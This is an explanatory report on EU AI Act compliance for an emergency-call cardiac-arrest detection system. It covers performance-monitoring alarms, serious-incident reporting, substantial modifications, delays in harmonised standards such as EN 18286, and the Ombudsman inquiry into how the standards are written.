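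An assessor with one day can't read everything, but can trace a few items through the records. The assessor can start with the declared sensitivity, ask for the list of calls it is based on, and then ask for the hospital record of one call picked at random. It is just as useful to pick a complaint from an emergency service and ask which risk, test or correction it led to. If nobody can answer, the procedures probably aren't being followed.

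### An alarm for missed arrests

The Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The draft of EN 18286 calls for the provider to define in advance what counts as a breach, which may be a single event, several events within a period or a gradual shift. If the provider can't observe the system directly, it must consider including monitoring tasks in the instructions for use. That applies here because the emergency service and the hospitals hold the data on outcomes.

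With about 167 arrests a month and a sensitivity of 90%, the provider expects 16.7 misses. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(167 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 3.9

A common rule is to sound an alarm at three standard deviations above the expected number:

16.7 + 3 × 3.9 ≈ 28.3

The alarm therefore sounds when a month has more than 28 misses.

| True sensitivity | Expected misses a month | Chance of an alarm that month |
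|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 25 | 22% |
| 80% | 33 | 83% |

The alarm usually detects a fall to 80% within a month, and it would give a false alarm only about once in 35 years. But a fall to 85%, the provider's own minimum, would go undetected for an average of four or five months of data.

The conventional limit of three standard deviations is a poor choice for this purpose. If the alarm sounded above 24 misses, about two standard deviations, it would catch a fall to 85% in 54% of months. It would also give a false alarm about once every three years, which would take up a few days of some engineers' time. The provider can also add up three months at a time, which makes small falls easier to detect but means they are reported later. In either case, it should calculate the limit from the actual number of arrests in the period, since a cold January may have far more than 167.

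This monitoring assumes that the provider knows which calls were arrests. If hospitals send outcomes only once a year, a fall to 80% in January may not set off the alarm until about 15 months later, after roughly 250 additional missed arrests. Sending outcomes monthly would improve the monitoring far more than better statistics would.

The provider will never learn some outcomes, because a patient may die at home without reaching a hospital or go to one in another region. Missed arrests are probably more likely to go unreported than flagged ones, because a flagged call usually brings a crew that records the arrest. If a fifth of the misses go unreported, a fall to 80% produces about 27 known misses a month instead of 33. The chance that the count exceeds 28 and triggers an alarm then drops from 83% to about 35%. The provider can look for the missing cases in death registers and report how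 many calls still have no known outcome.

The number of alerts gives a faster but less specific signal. The system raises about 480 alerts a month, and a sudden drop to 300 would show within days that something was wrong. But a fall in sensitivity to 80% would remove only about 17 alerts a month, which is less than the normal monthly variation. The alert count can therefore reveal a broken decoder, but it can't replace the hospital records.

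### Reporting serious incidents

The Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

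CEN-CENELEC gives the reporting deadlines as two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The provider must report once it finds a causal link or thinks one is reasonably plausible, and it may send an incomplete report first. Under the Act, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The definition fits a sudden breakdown better than a known error rate. Even when the emergency-call system works as declared, it and the dispatcher both miss about 45 arrests a year. Many of these patients would have died even with prompt help. The Act doesn't settle whether each death is an incident to which the system "indirectly" led or an expected result of its 90% sensitivity. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague.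 The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

A cautious provider would investigate all 45 and report those in which an alert could plausibly have saved the patient. If the system is also a medical device, the provider reports deaths under device law instead, and the AI Act's reporting procedure covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

The reporting deadlines start when the provider or the emergency service becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never asks hospitals for outcomes will have few incidents to report. An assessor should treat a year without reported incidents as a good sign only if the provider had a way to detect incidents.

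artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, and the 2026 amendment did not expressly move it. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk now start later, so the duty can hardly affect the emergency-call system before 2 December 2027.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider that corrects a fault changes the system it assessed. The change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider.

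*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to choose employees for promotion as well, and adds an analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes can affect who gets a job even if no one rewrites the tool, but CERRE finds them harder to classify: routine retraining on the last 12 months of applications, a lower cut-off set through the vendor's own menu, or a newer underlying language model.

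For the emergency-call system, the same test might give these answers:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The service moves the threshold within the range the provider tested and declared | No, the provider planned for it |
| The service moves the threshold outside that range, and sensitivity falls below 85% | Probably yes |
| The provider moves the software to a new server and confirms that nothing else has changed | No, compliance is unaffected |
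| The supplier replaces the language model that writes the summaries | Depends on the provider's plan and the effect on errors |
| The service lets alerts send ambulances automatically | Yes, the intended purpose has changed, and the service becomes the provider |

Systems that keep learning would need constant reassessment if every change triggered it. The Act therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, covered in the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. According to draft EN 18286, that description can include the expected changes in performance, a way to identify each version, a step-by-step procedure with test limits, and the combined effect of all the changes.

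Suppose the emergency-call provider plans to retrain the model every month on newly confirmed calls. A usable plan would state which calls may enter the training data and allow a release only if the new version meets the 85% criterion on calls that no earlier version has used. It would also require each version to be compared with the one originally assessed. If the plan instead required only that each version be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 85% after five updates and to 78% after a year.

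The draft introduces these elements with "can", which in a standard expresses a possibility, not a duty. A provider could therefore try to rely on a plan containing little more than "we will improve the model". CERRE points out that how broadly to define the first assessment is a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who bears the cost of later ones. An assessor should accept a planned change only if the plan specifies a result that would block the change.

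Even a well-planned update to one AI system can cause problems in a system that relies on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards. The second sets its alarm limits according to the first one's ratings. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its ratings for elderly patients become more accurate. But the second system was tested with the old ratings, so its warnings may get worse even though it has not been changed. Neither system, considered on its own, has undergone a substantial modification.

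The definition doesn't handle this case well, because it covers only one system at a time. The first provider can reduce the danger by announcing updates to everyone who uses its ratings, and the hospital can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks before switching. The second provider has to monitor its own results anyway, and should also set an alarm for changes in the incoming ratings.

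## Working while most of the standards are unfinished

The provider of the emergency-call system can't wait for the standards, because collecting enough recorded arrests and hospital outcomes takes a year or more. In early December 2026 it can rely on one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. For everything else it has drafts, international standards and guides, none of which gives a presumption of conformity.

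### From the first request to the first standard

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The replacement request of June 2025 set a new deadline, which JTC 21's secretariat gave as August 2026 in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament's research service gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake because it would have left only two months. By August 2026, JTC 21 had finished only the quality management standard.

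National standards bodies normally vote twice on a European standard. They comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, then hold a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved two shortcuts, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026.

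If a draft takes the second shortcut and skips the formal vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version, which it starts preparing straight after publication. A provider could therefore build its evidence around a standard with known faults and have to revise that evidence when the next version appears.

The quality management draft couldn't use this shortcut because it failed its enquiry. When voting closed at the end of January 2026, too few national bodies supported it, and they represented too small a share of the population. ETUC counted 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March to discuss disputed replies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that the revised text had passed its formal vote by 10 July. CEN and CENELEC adopted it two days later.

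EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation in October 2026. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its enquiry has to start almost immediately for the standard to have legal effect by 2 December 2027. In August 2026 the accuracy standard was still a new project. Skipping the formal vote would probably save a few months.

In February 2026 the working group was about to send the Commission a combined draft on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since split the trustworthiness draft, prEN 18229, from two parts into five, which lets the logging standard go ahead without an agreement on accuracy. Accuracy and robustness are now the furthest behind, although they are the areas where providers most need test methods.

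### Why the work is late

In its presentation, JTC 21's secretariat attributed the delay to the complexity and novelty of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Smith describes the committee as one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and adds that the Commission wants standards in areas with no existing state of the art. This is difficult because the Commission also requires each standard to reflect the state of the art. For human oversight of AI, the committee has to agree on good practice before many organisations have had time to develop any.

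The Commission also wants requirements that an assessor can check. It told the European Ombudswoman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, a year earlier. Their checklist required each standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

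These demands are hard to meet in a horizontal standard, because no single limit suits every sector. The committee can instead require each provider to set a limit and test against it, but then the provider chooses the most important number.

Under the checklist, requirements should also apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. This works for a pressure valve, but it is awkward for human oversight, which depends on trained staff, and impossible for a quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work.

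The Commission now reviews drafts before the public enquiry. This adds a step but may save time overall, because in the past the Commission often found faults only when the standards bodies submitted a finished text for citation. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which would have been an obvious shortcut for quality management.

Fundamental rights are another source of delay. In a letter of 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including them in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for the standards. Engineers are used to setting safety limits, such as how hot a kettle's handle may get, but few have had to decide what counts as an unjustified interference with privacy. The lawyers who know the case law have rarely written test methods.

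No source gives how many months each cause added. New technology doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, yet national bodies still disagreed enough to reject the first version of the quality management standard at enquiry.

### What sector standards add

Older product laws also rely on general standards, but narrower standards set many of the numerical requirements. Automated defibrillators are a close comparison because they also have to recognise a cardiac arrest. The international defibrillator standard, IEC 60601-2-4, requires these devices to detect more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm, in recordings with no interference and a strong enough signal. They must also withhold a shock for more than 95% of rhythms that don't need one.

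ISO 81060-2, the standard for testing automatic blood pressure monitors, requires the manufacturer to test the monitor on at least 85 people. Trained observers also measure each person's blood pressure by an accepted method. The average difference between the monitor's readings and the observers' may be at most 5 millimetres of mercury, with a standard deviation of at most 8. Because the standard sets these limits, an assessor doesn't have to ask the manufacturer to justify them.

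Machinery standards come in three layers. The first covers risk assessment for all machines, the second covers a safety feature such as a guard or light beam, and the third covers one kind of machine, such as a press. If standards conflict, the one for the particular machine normally takes precedence. Some of the numbers in the second layer apply to many industries. For example, ISO 13855 assumes a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second. If the machine takes half a second to stop, a light beam that detects the person has to be at least 0.8 metres plus an allowance away from it. The same distance works in a bakery and a car factory because people walk at similar speeds in both.

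The emergency-call provider can't just adopt the defibrillator's 90% figure, because a defibrillator measures the heart's electrical activity directly, while the call software has only a frightened caller's description and background noise. Experts can also check a defibrillator against recordings of known rhythms. But emergency services could agree on a similar standard for call-listening software, with a shared definition of cardiac arrest, a deadline for the alert and a minimum number of calls.

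In *Making digital regulation work*, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call sector-specific standards "vertical". Healthcare is ahead of most other sectors. In February 2026, ETUC reported a ballot on a proposed international specification for how health organisations should find and treat bias in AI. Hiring has no comparable tradition of technical standards, and an employer can't compare a rejected applicant's score with a trusted measurement of how well that person would have done the job.

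Sector standards also have disadvantages. They take years to write and require enough experts in each field. A committee on emergency-call software might consist mainly of the few companies that sell it, with nobody representing patients.

### Who writes the standards

This representation problem already affects the horizontal standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, that a few large companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

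The Commission replied that more than half of JTC 21's experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. This figure comes from a survey in spring 2025, which only 146 of the 195 eligible members and observers answered. If 74 of those who answered, just over half, belonged to these groups and none of the 49 who didn't answer did, the groups' share of all 195 would be 38%. An "independent" expert might also be a consultant with clients in the industry. The survey therefore neither proves the Commission's claim nor supports the charge of dominance by a few companies.

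The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, which a charity may not be able to afford. The EU helps by paying the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 a year for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. ANEC took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But only the national standards bodies vote on a European standard, so a group that loses an argument in the committee has to persuade those bodies.

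The public can't easily check who argued for what. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not receive the minutes directly, although several Commission officials can open the committee's folders on the platform.

In its reply to the Ombudswoman, the Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. Needing that knowledge is a good reason to let a provider's employee take part, but not to hide who the employer is. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

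Selling standards is part of that business model. The online shop iTeh, for example, sells EN 18286 as a download. The Commission accepts the 2024 court ruling on public access, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. On that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, but not the minutes that might explain why the drafters chose a particular clause.

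The standards bodies point to the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. They also told the Ombudswoman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But working documents still stay inside the organisations under their internal rules, so outsiders can object to a text during the enquiry without seeing which alternatives the committee rejected.

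These objections matter more for AI than for most products because AI standards involve value choices. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and rights as well as technical ones. The Commission responds that it checks each standard against the law before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament and national governments can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. If two drafts were both lawful but one protected patients better, the standards bodies would choose between them.

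### The outcome of the inquiry

The Ombudswoman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor this work in detail. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that duty and said that seven officials followed JTC 21 as observers.

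Anjinho was still not satisfied about transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the 2024 ruling covered only finished and approved standards and that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. This undermines the Commission's argument that the ruling excluded any overriding public interest in disclosing such documents.

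The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

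The result is better for the Commission than for Corporate Europe Observatory, but it doesn't settle the dispute over legitimacy. The inquiry was about whether the Commission did its job properly, so the Ombudswoman could not decide whether private organisations should write rules that affect people's rights. Her suggestions aren't binding, and she has no authority over the standards bodies.

### What a provider can use now

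While the other standards are unfinished, the emergency-call provider can combine several kinds of document:

| Document | Legal weight | Use for the emergency-call system |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | Organising tests, suppliers and corrections |
| Draft European standards | None | Preparing for the questions an assessor will probably ask |
| ISO/IEC standards | No presumption unless the Official Journal cites a European version | Choosing error measures and log fields |
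| Commission guidelines | Not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the Act | Interpreting open phrases |
| National guides, such as AESIA's | Not binding, and probably most persuasive in the country that wrote them | Worked examples |
| Common specifications | Presumption of conformity | None exist yet |

The October 2025 shortcut lets some drafts skip the formal vote if they pass their enquiry. The published text should then be close to the one the public saw, so a provider can start designing around the draft earlier. A draft that fails its enquiry can change a great deal, so the provider should record which version it used and which parts of its evidence depend on that version.

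The name of an international standard can mislead buyers about its legal effect. In February 2026, CEN and CENELEC were considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. If they adopt it, its name will include "EN", as a harmonised standard's does, but it is not intended to give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A buyer who sees "EN" on a certificate should check whether the Official Journal cites that standard for the Act.

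Guidelines could fill some of the gaps. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, and in February 2026 the Commission said it could issue guidance because the standards were late. A provider that followed such guidance would have a good argument before a national authority, but a court could still disagree, because only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

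Common specifications would be stronger. The Commission may adopt them if, for example, the standards bodies miss the deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal doesn't already cite a suitable standard and none is expected within a "reasonable period". The standards bodies have missed the deadline for most of the subjects, but the Act doesn't define a reasonable period. The logging standard is planned for May 2027, which may be soon enough to rule out common specifications on that subject. The case for them is better on accuracy, where the work is much further behind.

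In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would be free to read and written by a publicly accountable institution, but the Commission's caution is understandable. It would face the same lack of established practice as JTC 21, and would have to repeal its text once a harmonised standard covered the same requirements. A provider might then have to change its documentation twice.

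### Should the law have waited?

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, as part of the package described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Under the proposal, the rules would apply once standards and other support were available, or by fixed final dates if these were late. The legislators kept the final dates but removed the condition that standards and support be available first.

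A fixed date is the better choice. Under the original proposal, slow drafting could have delayed the law, and some of the companies it regulates help draft the standards. Even an expert acting in good faith has less reason to accept an imperfect compromise if their employer gains from every extra month.

The best argument for the delay is that providers need to know what authorities expect before they design a system. Without standards, a small company has to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret each phrase the law leaves open, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Authorities in two countries could also read the same phrase differently, so that one accepts a test with 200 arrests and the other demands 500. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily, so applying the law without standards could reduce competition.

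The postponement, which lasts 16 months for uses such as emergency calls, also exposes people to badly tested systems for longer. Suppose a competitor's system detects 80% of cardiac arrests, but the company has never tested it properly and believes it detects 90%. At a service with 2,000 arrests a year, the system would flag about 267 fewer arrests over those 16 months than the company expects. Dispatchers would recognise some of these patients unaided. The Act wouldn't necessarily have prevented deaths among the others, but it would have required the company to test the system before selling it.

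The postponement affects some products for much longer than 16 months, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. Companies therefore have more time to release systems that may not have to meet the requirements for years.

Laws can also work without harmonised standards. The GDPR has required "appropriate" security for personal data since 2018, and authorities have fined companies for falling short, even though no harmonised standard defines "appropriate". The lack of a definition caused uncertainty, but companies still had to think about security and document what they did.

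The delay is easiest to justify where a standard will change how a provider builds its system. The logging draft, for example, affects which events the software records and how long it keeps them, and adding these functions later is expensive. The delay is much harder to justify for accuracy, because the emergency-call provider will probably have to choose and defend its own 85% limit in December 2027, as it would have in August 2026.
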